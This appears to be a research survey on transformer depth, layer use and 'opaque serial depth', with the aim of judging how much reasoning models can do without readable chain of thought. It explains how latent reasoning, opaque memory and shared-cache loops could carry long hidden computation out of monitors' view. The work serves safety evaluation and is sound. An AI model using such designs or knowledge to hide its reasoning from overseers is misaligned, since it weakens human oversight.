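Together, these results make it hard to conclude from a failed training run that a model of a given depth cannot do a task. For an inability argument, the best result across many runs, training signals and orders of examples is more relevant than the average. Even the best result is only a lower bound on what a model of that depth can do.

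### Agents that change at certain depths

The experiments on transformers mostly show abilities growing steadily with depth. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025), abilities grow more abruptly. The paper's agents control simulated bodies and learn to reach goals by trial and error, without rewards or demonstrations. Their networks have up to 1,024 layers, whereas networks for such agents usually have fewer than ten.

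Performance often stayed low as the networks got deeper and then jumped at a particular depth, which differed between environments. Behaviour also changed with depth. A humanoid with a four-layer network threw itself towards the goal, while one with 16 layers walked upright. In a maze, an agent with 256 layers learned to vault over a wall.

This shows that adding layers can produce qualitatively new behaviour in a trained network, and that performance at smaller depths may give little warning of it. The result is serious evidence against the view that abilities build up smoothly with depth. But an agent of this kind gathers its own training data by acting. A slightly better agent reaches new places, learns from them and improves further, so a small benefit from depth could grow into a large jump. A language model trained on a fixed collection of text doesn't have that feedback loop, although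 one trained by reinforcement learning may.

The networks are also feedforward networks without attention, and they output movements instead of text, so their critical depths don't show how many layers a language model needs for a task. The researchers found these depths by training networks of different sizes, not by deriving them from a theorem, and a different training method might have produced the same behaviour with fewer layers.

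### Why random inputs are the favourable case

A5 with uniformly random moves is close to ideal for finding a depth threshold. All but one of the 60 possible moves change the positions of the cups, and a model that makes one mistake has the wrong arrangement from then on, unless a later mistake cancels it. Knowing only some of the moves doesn't narrow down the answer. Accuracy therefore falls from nearly perfect to 1 in 60 once the sequence gets too long for the model.

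In the corridor, by contrast, touching a wall wipes out all earlier mistakes. A model that follows only the last few dozen moves will usually be right if wall contacts are frequent. Practical tasks probably contain many points like this, where earlier history stops mattering. They also contain familiar patterns that a model can recognise without working through them. On such inputs, accuracy may decline slowly with length, or not at all, and there may be no clear depth at which models start to succeed.

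Researchers also know the structure of these synthetic tasks in advance. They can count the moves, prove which shortcuts exist and generate as many labelled examples as they need. For a task such as finding a software vulnerability, nobody knows the smallest number of serial steps, so evaluators have no formula to compare with the results. They would have to infer a threshold from the models' scores. They would face the same uncertainty about training as with A4 × Z5, but without a proof that a shallow solution exists.

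Another problem is that the largest transformer in these experiments has only 24 layers. Extending Merrill and Sabharwal's line to larger models gives about 1,000 moves for 32 layers and about a million for 80. These figures lie far outside the data, and the results of He and colleagues suggest that even the slope depends on the training method. If the line did hold, an 80-layer model trained specifically for the task could follow about a million moves in a single pass, so length alone would put very few harmful tasks out of its reach.

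## How large language models use their layers

Training on the shell game rewards a small transformer for every extra step it can follow. Large language models learn mostly from ordinary text, where the next word rarely needs much step-by-step work, so they may not use all their layers for serial computation. Researchers have tested this by interfering with trained models one layer at a time.

### Ways of looking inside

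The main methods rely on the fact that each layer adds its result to the vector it receives:

- **Skipping.** The researcher passes the vector around one layer unchanged and records how much the outputs of later layers change. A large change means that those layers build on the missing one.
- **Swapping.** The researcher exchanges two layers. If accuracy hardly changes, neither layer depended much on the other's result.
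- **Reading early predictions.** The "logit lens" applies the network's final step to the vector from an earlier layer, which gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. A "tuned lens" first trains a small adapter for each layer, because early layers may store information in a different form.
- **Erasing.** The researcher replaces the vector at one token with an average vector. If the answer stays the same, the model had already taken what it needed from that token.

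None of these methods counts serial steps directly. A layer can be essential to the answer and still work in parallel with its neighbours.

### The second half of the network

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) applied most of these methods to Meta's Llama 3.1 models and Alibaba's Qwen 3 models. In the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, several measurements changed sharply around the middle layers. The later layers, except the last few, changed the vector much less relative to its size than the earlier layers did. Skipping one of them had little effect on the layers after it and almost none on the computation at later tokens. The early predictions also began to match the final one around the middle layers.

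Skipping a late layer still disturbed the prediction of the current token about as much as skipping an early one. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the layers makes many separate adjustments to the next-token probabilities rather than producing intermediate results for other layers to use. Later layers have fewer layers above them to influence, so their effect on other layers must decline somewhat, but this alone would produce a gradual decline.

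Harder problems did not seem to use more layers. The team calculated a "depth score", the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later computation. The score did not rise with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems or with the number of facts a question required. On an arithmetic problem, erasing showed that Llama 3.1 8B used all the numbers until about the middle of the network, whereas a model working through the sum in order would have finished with some of them earlier.

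In the same study, linear maps trained to predict the vectors inside a 48-layer Qwen 2.5 model from those inside a 28-layer one worked best between layers at the same relative depth. This suggests that the deeper model spreads similar work over more layers, which weakens the claim that a model will gain a new ability once it reaches a given depth. In a regression on 132 open models, deeper models scored better even after controlling for width, but finer adjustments to the vectors could produce that improvement without a longer chain of computation.

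The evidence for these conclusions is limited. Most of the experiments used just ten grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K test, and the linear maps covered only one pair of models. Qwen 3 32B was also an exception, because it used all its layers and only started combining information across tokens at around layer 40.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, tested Qwen 2.5 models with 28 to 64 layers. They found that the share of layers in use stayed about the same for larger models, for harder problems, and for versions trained to write long chains of thought. But the size of that share depended on how they measured it. For the 64-layer base model on GSM8K, the three estimates were:

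| Where the "effective" layers end | Layers in use |
|---|---|
| Layers switch from erasing information to strengthening it | 47 of 64 |
| The early prediction's divergence from the final one falls below half its maximum | 58 of 64 |
| The five likeliest tokens overlap with the final five by more than 30% | 60 of 64 |

For one small model, the second measure gave two layers in use out of 28 on GSM8K but 21 and 25 on two other tests. Hu and colleagues acknowledge their measures are somewhat unstable. A constant share also means the number of layers in use grows with the model's depth, so a deeper model may still be able to take more steps.

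The pattern also appears in models trained on protein sequences. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports that skipping many of the later layers in a 15-billion-parameter protein model had little effect on the layers that followed.

### Layers that average out errors

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why so many layers seem to do similar work. It compares three possibilities: each layer could build a more abstract result from the previous layer's output, the layers could take small steps along a smooth path, or many layers could make similar rough estimates whose errors partly cancel.

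Their measurements support averaging. In Pythia-410m, the middle layers each turned the vector by a similar small angle for 99.6% of tokens. Deeper Pythia models made smaller turns per layer, and successive changes pointed in largely unrelated directions, which doesn't fit a smooth path. From about 200 data points on the Chinchilla family of models, they also estimated that the depth-dependent part of the prediction error falls as depth to the power −1.2 ± 0.3. Averaging should give a power of −1, while a well-trained smooth path gave −3 in small test networks.

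If this is right, going from 40 to 80 layers mostly makes the same computation more accurate. But these results are averages over ordinary text. A long serial computation that the model needs for only one token in ten thousand would barely affect the averages, and a harmful task might depend on that kind of computation.

Liu and colleagues also allow for a weaker kind of serial work, in which groups of layers perform different functions and the layers within each group average out errors. For example, they found that when a larger Pythia model completed "The Space Needle is in downtown", an earlier group of layers retrieved information about the Space Needle and a later group used it to produce "Seattle". A model organised like this might take only a few serial steps, however many layers it has.

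### What breaks when layers are missing

Pruning experiments, which permanently remove layers, can make depth look less necessary than it is. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test about how a passage continues. Removing early layers greatly reduced performance, but removing middle or late ones made almost no difference.

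Multiple-choice tests can miss the damage from removing layers, however. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) removed eight attention or feedforward layers from a Mistral model. The model's multiple-choice scores stayed close to the original, but its performance collapsed on tasks where it had to write the answer. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that pruned models often failed to produce the answer to a question even when they could still pick it from a list.

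A model with layers removed has many chances to go wrong in a long answer, so failures on long answers don't by themselves show that a single pass needs those layers. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) tested a single pass by asking for the first token of the answer to arithmetic problems such as (7 + 5) − 6. Removing one layer near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B sharply reduced accuracy on 200 such problems.

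Further training repaired only part of the damage from removing several layers. After training on GSM8K-style problems, a pruned Llama model's score on that test rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, but the full model scored 79.3%. The missing layers therefore helped with arithmetic, although the results don't establish that they worked in sequence. Shrestha and colleagues caution that their experiments, most of which used a single graphics processor, do not prove that full recovery is impossible.

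### Two facts in one pass

Questions that combine two facts test serial computation more directly. To answer "Who is the spouse of the singer of 'Imagine'?" immediately, a model has to look up John Lennon and then use that to look up Yoko Ono. Earlier research suggests that models store each fact mostly in a few neighbouring layers. The second fact has to be in a later layer than the first. If the fact about the song is in layer 20 and the fact about the marriage is in layer 10, the model finds "John Lennon" too late to look up his spouse.

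Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, point out that if models spread facts evenly over their layers, two facts would be in the right order about half the time. They would be in the right order more often if models stored some facts in several places.

Real questions are a poor test of whether a model can combine two facts without writing out its reasoning, because the model may have read the combined answer during training. Balesni and colleagues therefore invented people and cities, with facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 such pairs. For 450 pairs, the training data also included the combined question, such as where Russ's spouse was born, and its answer. The models learned the individual facts. For the other 243 pairs, they could usually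 combine the two facts when they wrote out their reasoning, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

The team trained Llama 3 8B again, with the first fact of each pair confined to its early layers and the second to later ones. Accuracy without written reasoning stayed near chance, so the order of the layers was not the only obstacle. Training the model to represent the intermediate person in layer 10 didn't help either.

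The model did better when one of the facts was real. For example, the team taught Llama 3 8B that an invented person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model answered about 20% of these combined questions correctly without written reasoning. It knew only about 65% of the real facts, so it would have scored about 65% if it had combined facts perfectly. No text from its original training could have linked the invented person to the answer, so the model must have combined the facts itself. It also beat chance when both facts were invented but appeared in the same training document or in the prompt.

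Nobody has fully explained this contrast. Balesni and colleagues suspect that the vector that makes a model output "Hay" is in the wrong form for looking up facts about Hay. They also summarise earlier studies of how models process such questions across their layers. In one, models often identified the intermediate entity but then failed to use it. In another, Claude 3.5 Haiku had genuine two-step circuits alongside shortcuts.

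An evaluator who had used only the separately taught, invented facts would have wrongly concluded that Llama 3 8B cannot perform even two lookups in a row. The two-hop results also suggest caution in interpreting Csordás and colleagues' failure to find composition, since Llama models evidently compose facts some of the time. Models combine facts more easily when they are in the prompt, as they may be in many harmful tasks.

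### Training that puts later layers to work

Late layers contribute little partly because of how models are trained. The vector grows longer as layers add to it, so each new addition changes its direction less. Two training methods change this.

Depth growing trains a shallow model for a while, then copies a block of middle layers and inserts the copy, repeating this until the model reaches full depth. The copies start out identical but can diverge, so the final network has the same architecture as an ordinary one. Looping, by contrast, keeps the weights of every repetition identical.

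*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary and depth-grown models with 24 layers and 1.7 billion parameters. One test asked for the final value of a variable after a series of assignments, such as a = 3, b = 8, c = a. The ordinary model nearly reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer.

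*From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) adds looped models to the comparison. The table shows accuracy on short maths word problems and on simple reasoning tasks, including variable assignment and copying words.

| Model | Distinct layers | Layers applied | Simple reasoning | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, shallow | 4 | 4 | 16.6% | 2.2% |
| Looped six times | 4 | 24 | 33.8% | 3.4% |
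| Ordinary | 24 | 24 | 34.6% | 13.6% |
| Grown | 24 | 24 | 48.0% | 18.2% |

On the simple tasks, four layers applied six times did almost as well as 24 different layers. They did much worse on word problems and on questions that depend on stored knowledge, which probably require more distinct weights. The grown model beat the ordinary one on both measures. An evaluator could not have predicted this from the number of layers or the average error in predicting ordinary text, which were the same for both models.

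Looping also changed how the network used its layers, with late layers continuing to alter the prediction much as they did in grown models. Kapl and colleagues then repeated a four-layer block in the middle of the grown models without any further training. This improved accuracy on a word-copying task, in the best case doubling it. One repetition gave most of the gain, and more than two often made the results worse. Repeating a block rarely helped the ordinary model.

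But an ordinary model can learn to use the repetition. With one block looped during the last 15% of training, the ordinary model scored 12.6% on GSM8K, compared with 10.6% after the same training without the loop. The grown model scored 17.4% with the loop and 13.3% without it. Released models have since used looping. Raschka describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs its 22 layers twice, and notes that its developers got better results by training it this way from the start than by converting a finished model.

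Low measured use of later layers is poor evidence that a model reasons badly. The 2025 comparison included a method that rescales the input to each layer, which is meant to make later layers contribute more. By the team's measures, the resulting model used its later layers even less than the ordinary model did, yet it scored 44% on the simple reasoning tasks, compared with the ordinary model's 35%.

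### Why unused depth is a weak basis for safety

For Llama 3.1 70B, the layer-skipping results suggest that only about 40 of the 80 layers build substantially on one another, so the layer count overstates the model's serial computation by a factor of about two. If those 40 layers work in groups that average out errors, the factor is larger. For the 64-layer Qwen 2.5 model, the three estimates by Hu and colleagues exclude between 6% and 27% of the layers. Researchers have no agreed way to convert a layer count into a number of serial steps, and of these figures, only the full count gives a firm upper limit.

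A developer might still argue that a model is safe because it leaves much of its depth unused. Some evidence suggests that a model's use of depth would be hard to change. When Csordás and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on arithmetic for 10,000 steps, its use of depth barely changed. However, small models they trained on arithmetic from scratch used more layers for later steps of a calculation. Light fine-tuning may therefore leave the spare layers unused, but training a new model with the same architecture may bring them into use.

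Models with only eight layers learned to follow about 110 moves of the shell game, so 40 idle layers could in principle support a much longer computation. A safety argument that relied on these layers staying idle would need new measurements after every round of training, on tasks that resemble the harm more closely than grade-school arithmetic does.

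## Counting the serial depth of a real model

The number of layers is an imprecise measure of serial computation, regardless of how a trained model uses them. A step that rescales a vector might count as a separate layer or as part of the next one, and an attention layer involves more sequential computation than a single matrix multiplication. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) avoids this problem by treating the whole model as a circuit and counting gates. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through that circuit between human-readable points. It is a finite number for a particular model, unlike membership of TC0.

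### From layers to gates

The wires of this circuit carry fixed-precision numbers instead of single bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues permit two kinds of gate, and each gate adds one level. One kind combines two numbers with an operation such as addition or multiplication. The other applies a piecewise smooth function, such as the ReLU, to a single number. Because no gate takes more than two numbers, adding up *n* numbers takes a tree of ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ levels.

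Their worked example is a feedforward network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU neurons each, and one output:

1. Each neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies the ReLU, which takes 2 levels.
2. Each neuron in the second hidden layer multiplies four values by weights (1 level), adds them (2 levels) and applies the ReLU (1 level), which makes 4.
3. The output multiplies four values by weights and adds them, in 3 levels.

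This circuit has a depth of 9. But the model's serial depth is the lowest depth among all circuits that compute the same function with a number of gates polynomial in the number of weights. Taking the minimum makes the measure independent of how programmers wrote the model, and the size limit excludes giant lookup tables.

Finding the shallowest circuit for a real model is probably intractable, so researchers can only describe one circuit and conclude that the model's depth is no greater than that circuit's. This bound can be loose even for the small network. Once its weights are fixed, the network computes a piecewise linear function of one number, which can be a single gate under the rules, so its true depth is 1.

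The count also depends on which points are listed as readable, because a path ends at each one. In an ordinary language model, every token counts as readable, so the opaque serial depth of a long answer is the depth of one forward pass at the longest context, however many tokens the model writes.

### Bounds for the Gemma models

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models. They also released a program that calculates a bound automatically from a model's code. These are the results at each model's maximum context length:

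| Model | Layers | Bound by hand | Bound by program | Levels per layer, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 | 173 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 | 183 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 | 182 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 | 188 |

The program takes seconds, whereas a careful hand count can take hours, but the program's bounds are about 28% higher because it follows the code literally. For example, if the code adds up six products and then adds a constant, the program counts 5 levels, although including the constant in the sum would take only 4.

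The hand counts are nearly proportional to the number of layers, and the length of the prompt hardly affects them. For the largest model, the bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens. Going from one token to 128,000 adds 340 levels, or 3%.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also ran the program on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many feedforward networks and sends each token through only a few of them. It uses 11 billion of its 91 billion weights for each token. The program gave a depth of 4,096, much less than for Gemma 3 12B. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that mixture-of-experts models probably have lower depth than ordinary ones. However, this model had only 28 layers, and they evaluated it at 512 tokens instead of 128,000.

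Later figures for Gemma 4 show the opposite. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) used the same program at 256,000 tokens and got 21,235 for the 26-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and 13,750 for the ordinary 31-billion-parameter one. The use of experts therefore doesn't by itself determine which model has the higher count.

### Redwood Research's version

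Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a more specific test for readable points. They worked on it at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and call the resulting measure NLS depth. The test has three conditions:

- Pre-training taught the model to produce human-understandable output at that point. Text, code and images all qualify.
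- The model can output only tokens that got their meaning from this pre-training, apart from a few markers with an assigned meaning, such as the one that ends a text.
- Developers have not changed the model so that it treats the tokens as another type of data, for instance as a code for its internal vectors.

These conditions also exclude any training that passes gradients back through the tokens, because such training would adjust the tokens to suit later layers, regardless of what the tokens mean to a human.

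A developer can apply the test before training, using the architecture and the training plan. This is one reason Redwood Research suggests that companies use opaque serial depth as a baseline in published policies on architecture. However, ordinary reinforcement learning never changes the count, even if it turns the chain of thought into gibberish. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who are less permissive, expect that a large increase in reinforcement learning could make written reasoning less readable. They suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone.

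The circuits also differ. Sheffield and colleagues allow at most 10²⁶ gates, each of which can be any function that turns two 32-bit values into one. They prefer a fixed limit because "polynomial" is meaningful only for a family of growing networks, not for a single model.

For a standard transformer with *L* layers, vectors of length *d* and a context of *S* tokens, they give this approximation:

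NLS depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

Most of these levels come from adding up long lists. Each layer computes three sums of length *d*, which take ⌈log₂ *d*⌉ levels each, and one over the feedforward part's hidden neurons, which usually number 4*d* and so take ⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + 2. Comparing queries with keys of length 128 takes 7 levels, and combining information from all the tokens takes ⌈log₂ *S*⌉. Everything else takes 8 levels, and 2 + 7 + 8 gives the 17.

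For 80 layers, vectors of length 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens, the logarithms are 13 and 17. Each layer takes 52 + 17 + 17 = 86 levels, and the whole model takes 6,880. Doubling each quantity in turn gives:

| Model | Levels per layer | NLS depth |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 86 | 6,880 |
| Twice the context | 87 | 6,960 |
| Twice the width | 90 | 7,200 |
| Twice the layers | 86 | 13,760 |

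Doubling the width adds less than 5% to the serial depth, while doubling the number of layers doubles it. This agrees with the theorems and training experiments, in which adding layers was a much more efficient way to gain serial steps than adding width.

### Two bounds for one model

For Gemma 3 1B, Sheffield and colleagues get a bound of 1,954, less than half of the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated by hand. Most of the difference arises inside the layers. In 22 of the 26 layers, attention covers only the last 512 tokens. Each of these layers takes 169 levels in the older count and 73 in the newer one, for three reasons:

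- **Combined operations.** The weights are constants, so one of Redwood's gates can multiply two inputs by their weights, add the results and apply the ReLU. The older rules need three levels for this.
- **Packing.** Gemma stores its activations as 16-bit numbers. Two of them fit into a 32-bit value, so the first gate in a sum can take in four numbers instead of two.
- **Parallel work.** Normalisation accounts for 82 of the 169 levels in the older count, because each rescaling has to finish before the next operation begins. Sheffield and colleagues calculate the scaling factor alongside the next matrix multiplication and apply it afterwards.

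The older rules would also permit much of this parallel work, so 4,490 isn't the lowest possible bound even under Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition. Someone who counts more cleverly can lower a model's figure without changing the model. Two figures are therefore comparable only if they follow the same rules and the counts have been optimised to a similar degree.

### How other architectures change the count

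The count changes far more when a model can pass information from one step to the next without writing it down. For the 80-layer model, the two papers' rules imply roughly these depths:

| Design | Longest opaque path | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | One forward pass | 6,880 |
| All layers looped twice | Two passes through the layers | 13,760 |
| Text diffusion, 48 steps, passing on only tokens | One pass | 6,880 |
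| Text diffusion, 48 steps, also passing on vectors | 48 passes | 330,000 |
| Latent reasoning, 1,000 steps | 1,000 passes | 6.9 million |
| Opaque memory kept between conversations | Every earlier use of the memory | No fixed limit |

In latent reasoning, as in Meta's experimental COCONUT method, the model feeds its final vector back into the first layer instead of choosing a token. A text diffusion model starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block several times. If it passes only the revised tokens to the next revision, each revision ends at a readable point.

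With opaque memory, a model stores vectors and reads them in later conversations. A stored vector may depend on an older one, which may depend on one older still, so neither the number of layers nor the context length limits the length of this chain of dependencies.

Recurrent layers update a hidden state at each token, so in a classic recurrent network an opaque path can run along the text from token to token as well as up through the layers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count up to *L* + *T* steps on such a path. With *L* = 80 layers and *T* = 131,072 tokens, that makes 131,152 steps instead of 80.

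Mamba and DeltaNet, two newer kinds of recurrent layer, add much less serial depth. Their updates are linear in the hidden state, so a circuit can combine them in pairs, as in the tree for the A5 word problem. Sheffield and colleagues therefore assign these models only moderately higher depth than a comparable transformer, even when the software processes the tokens one at a time.

Serial depth doesn't measure the amount of parallel computation. If many latent-reasoning agents exchanged vectors instead of text, their combined depth might be little greater than that of one agent running for the same time, but far more computation would be hidden. Sheffield and colleagues suggest also tracking the total computation that AI systems perform together without communicating through readable tokens.

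### Loops that share a cache

The figure for looped transformers assumes that information never goes from a late loop back to an early one. This is true in a common design, where the model caches the keys and values from each loop separately. A token at its third loop attends only to what earlier tokens stored at their third loop. Any opaque path through a ten-loop model therefore passes through at most ten loops.

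An argument from September 2026 shows how a shared cache can let a model exceed this limit. Suppose a model runs ten loops per token but has only five cache slots, which it reuses to save memory. At the sixth loop, it overwrites what it stored at the first. The next token's first loop then reads what the previous token stored at its sixth. The new token can carry this result through five more loops and pass it on in the same way.

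Each token can therefore add about five loops to the chain. After 1,000 tokens the chain could be about 5,000 loops long, although no token went through more than ten, and even if the text were meaningless filler. Sheffield and colleagues agree that sharing a cache between depths would make NLS depth grow in proportion to the number of tokens. They note that Geiping and colleagues had already proposed such sharing in a 2025 paper on looped transformers.

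*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* is more reassuring about looped transformers. It discusses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which may be looped, according to some press reports. The essay argues that loops, unlike classic recurrent networks, don't build up an unbounded hidden state over a whole output, and that extra loops presumably stop helping at some point. This is a good argument if each loop has its own cache. If loops share one, limiting the loops per token doesn't limit the depth of the whole output. An evaluator therefore needs to know how the cache works and whether a reported depth covers one token or the whole output.

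### Slow growth in open models

Sheffield and colleagues find that the NLS depth of open-weight models correlates strongly with the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. No open-weight model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000. Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that.

Depth has grown roughly in proportion to the fourth root of the number of active parameters, the weights a model uses for each token. Making a model 16 times larger in this sense only doubles its depth. To forecast future growth, Sheffield and colleagues combine this with two other trends:

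1. The usual rule for efficient training is to increase active parameters in proportion to the square root of the training compute. Depth then grows with the eighth root of compute.
2. The compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold per year. The eighth root of 5 is about 1.22, so depth would grow by 22% per year and double every three to four years.

A change of architecture could increase depth much more than this trend. Running all the layers twice would add as much depth as three or four years of ordinary growth, and 1,000 steps of latent reasoning would add as much as about 34 years. A forecast based on past layer counts wouldn't account for such a change, so an evaluator can't rely on it for a model whose architecture is secret.

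### Disagreements about what is readable

The two definitions can give very different counts for the same design. In one experimental method, a model feeds a weighted mixture of several likely tokens into its next step instead of a single token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider these mixtures readable, because they still consist of tokens and the training is unchanged. Sheffield and colleagues consider them opaque, because such mixtures did not appear in pre-training. After 1,000 steps, the two counts differ by a factor of about 1,000.

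Engels and colleagues studied a similar question in DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model that Google DeepMind built from the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4. Between revisions, the model passes on a block of tokens and one vector per position. With 48 revisions, its serial depth is at most 608,016 if the vectors are opaque and 23,571 if they are readable. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, which would cut the larger figure to about a third.

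Engels and colleagues tested how much the vectors contain by restricting each one to information about its eight most likely tokens. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. It also did as well when they kept only tokens with a probability above 3%, most of which were guesses at the final text or close to it. This is good evidence that the vectors usually carry little hidden reasoning. But the scores are averages, and they leave open whether the restriction fails on particular problems. Engels and colleagues also warn that different training could make such vectors harder to read.

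Sheffield and colleagues still count DiffusionGemma as having high depth, because pre-training didn't give its vectors a clear human-readable meaning. They doubt that methods for reading a model's internal state can fully replace written reasoning, and expect those methods to work less well on larger models. For a safety case, the larger count is the cautious choice, because wrongly treating the vectors as readable would hide most of the serial computation.

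### Possible steps and real abilities

Some of the levels in a count contribute nothing to a model's reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model with 61 layers, has an unusually high NLS depth because each layer repeatedly rescales two small tables of numbers. Each rescaling procedure adds 100 levels, for a total of 12,200 (61 × 2 × 100). But each procedure works on only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it can't carry out dangerous reasoning.

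Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition. They point out that if gates took 256-bit values instead of 32-bit ones, a single gate could do the whole procedure, which would then add 122 levels instead of 12,200. But larger gates would require other changes to the definition, because a single gate could then also compute whole learned parts of a network. They would rather make exceptions for clear cases like this one, or develop a measure that gives less weight to steps that do little computation.

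Even without such anomalies, the count is hard to use in an inability argument. One of Redwood's gates can multiply two A5 permutations, so a tree of 17 levels can follow the shell game through all 131,072 moves that fit into the 80-layer model's context. The model's ceiling of 6,880 levels is far above 17, so it doesn't rule this out. To show that the model can't do a harmful task in one pass, a developer would have to prove that every permitted circuit for the task needs more than 6,880 levels.

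Nobody has a proof like that for a realistic task. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention planning in a changing environment as a problem that circuits of logarithmic depth probably can't solve, but that result is also asymptotic.

A higher count doesn't establish that a model has an ability either, because training doesn't change the count. The count is 6,880 even for an 80-layer model with random weights, which can do nothing useful. In trained models, other things matter besides depth. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model is better at predicting text, and after some architecture changes. An evaluator who wants to know how many of the possible steps a model can use has to test the model.

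## What deployed models do without written reasoning

Researchers measure no-CoT ability by making a model answer questions immediately, without written reasoning, and comparing its successes with how long a person would need. They usually report a no-CoT time horizon, which is how long a person would take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate under this condition.

### From a forced answer to a time horizon

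The tester has to stop the model from reasoning in text. Some models have a setting for this, but the programmer Simon Willison notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not. For *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, the testers set Astra's reasoning effort to low and instructed it to give the final answer as its first token. OpenAI's interface reported that Astra used no hidden reasoning tokens.

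Outsiders have to trust that count. Rohan Subramani, who tested Astra in a similar way, offers some indirect support. Astra still got some of his hardest questions wrong, which would be surprising if it were working through them in hidden text.

Each question also needs a human time, from volunteers or from an estimate. The tester then fits a curve in which the odds of success fall as tasks get longer:

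ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −*a* ln(*t* / *h*)

Here *p* is the success rate after a correction for guessing, *t* is the time a human takes, *h* is the 50% horizon and *a* is the steepness of the curve. If *a* is large, the model goes from reliable success to failure within a narrow range of task lengths, and *h* can be estimated precisely. If *a* is small, a slight change in the scores changes the estimate of *h* a lot.

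Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research applied this method to mathematics problems in December 2025. He estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and found that horizons had been doubling about every nine months. He used a language model to estimate how long the problems would take humans. If those estimates were all 50% too high, the horizon would be about 2.3 minutes, but the doubling time would stay the same.

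### Eight minutes to an hour

The Astra estimate uses the test suite from an earlier paper, *Think Fast*, which put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 3 minutes. The testers estimated Astra's horizon at between 8 minutes and 1 hour, probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

These two figures don't prove that Astra is better, because the 95% interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. The individual benchmark scores are stronger evidence. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of 37 benchmarks, and its average score was 19.5 percentage points higher.

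The suite was too easy to give Astra a clear horizon. Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks, and the suite contains few long tasks that it could fail. On the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the fitted curve had a steepness of only 0.276 and a horizon of 2.5 hours. The curve is so flat that raising the success rate at 2.5 hours from 50% to 55% would double the horizon to about 5 hours.

The testers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with human completion times from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. Every benchmark has equal weight in the fit, so these invented scores make up almost a quarter of the data. The table shows how adding them affects the horizon. The medians come from repeatedly resampling the data, so they differ somewhat from the single best fit.

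| Imaginary benchmarks scored zero | Median horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to no upper limit |
| One, at 32 hours | 1.6 hours | 11 minutes to 219 hours |
| Three, at 4, 8 and 16 hours | 43 minutes | 10 minutes to 5.1 hours |
| Ten, from 2 to 96 hours | 23 minutes | 8 minutes to 1 hour |
| Twenty, starting at 1 hour | 13 minutes | 6 to 28 minutes |

The testers defend the zeros by noting that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles, so it would probably fail longer versions of them. A commenter on *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* finds this unconvincing. Based on the real scores, the commenter would not be surprised if Astra succeeded on 60% of tasks that take people 2 to 4 hours, and concludes only that the horizon, if there is one, is probably longer than 8 minutes.

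An inability argument requires the upper end of the range, which comes almost entirely from the assumed zeros. The lower end depends mostly on real results and changes little from row to row.

Other ways of handling the data give shorter horizons. Leaving out the benchmarks where scores barely vary between questions gives 9.2 minutes, but this removes much of what Astra is good at. The 16 benchmarks with a usable horizon of their own range from 15 seconds to 2.6 hours, with a median of 2 to 3 minutes. The choice of method makes little difference at 80% reliability, where the fit gives 1 minute without the imaginary benchmarks and 1.5 minutes with them.

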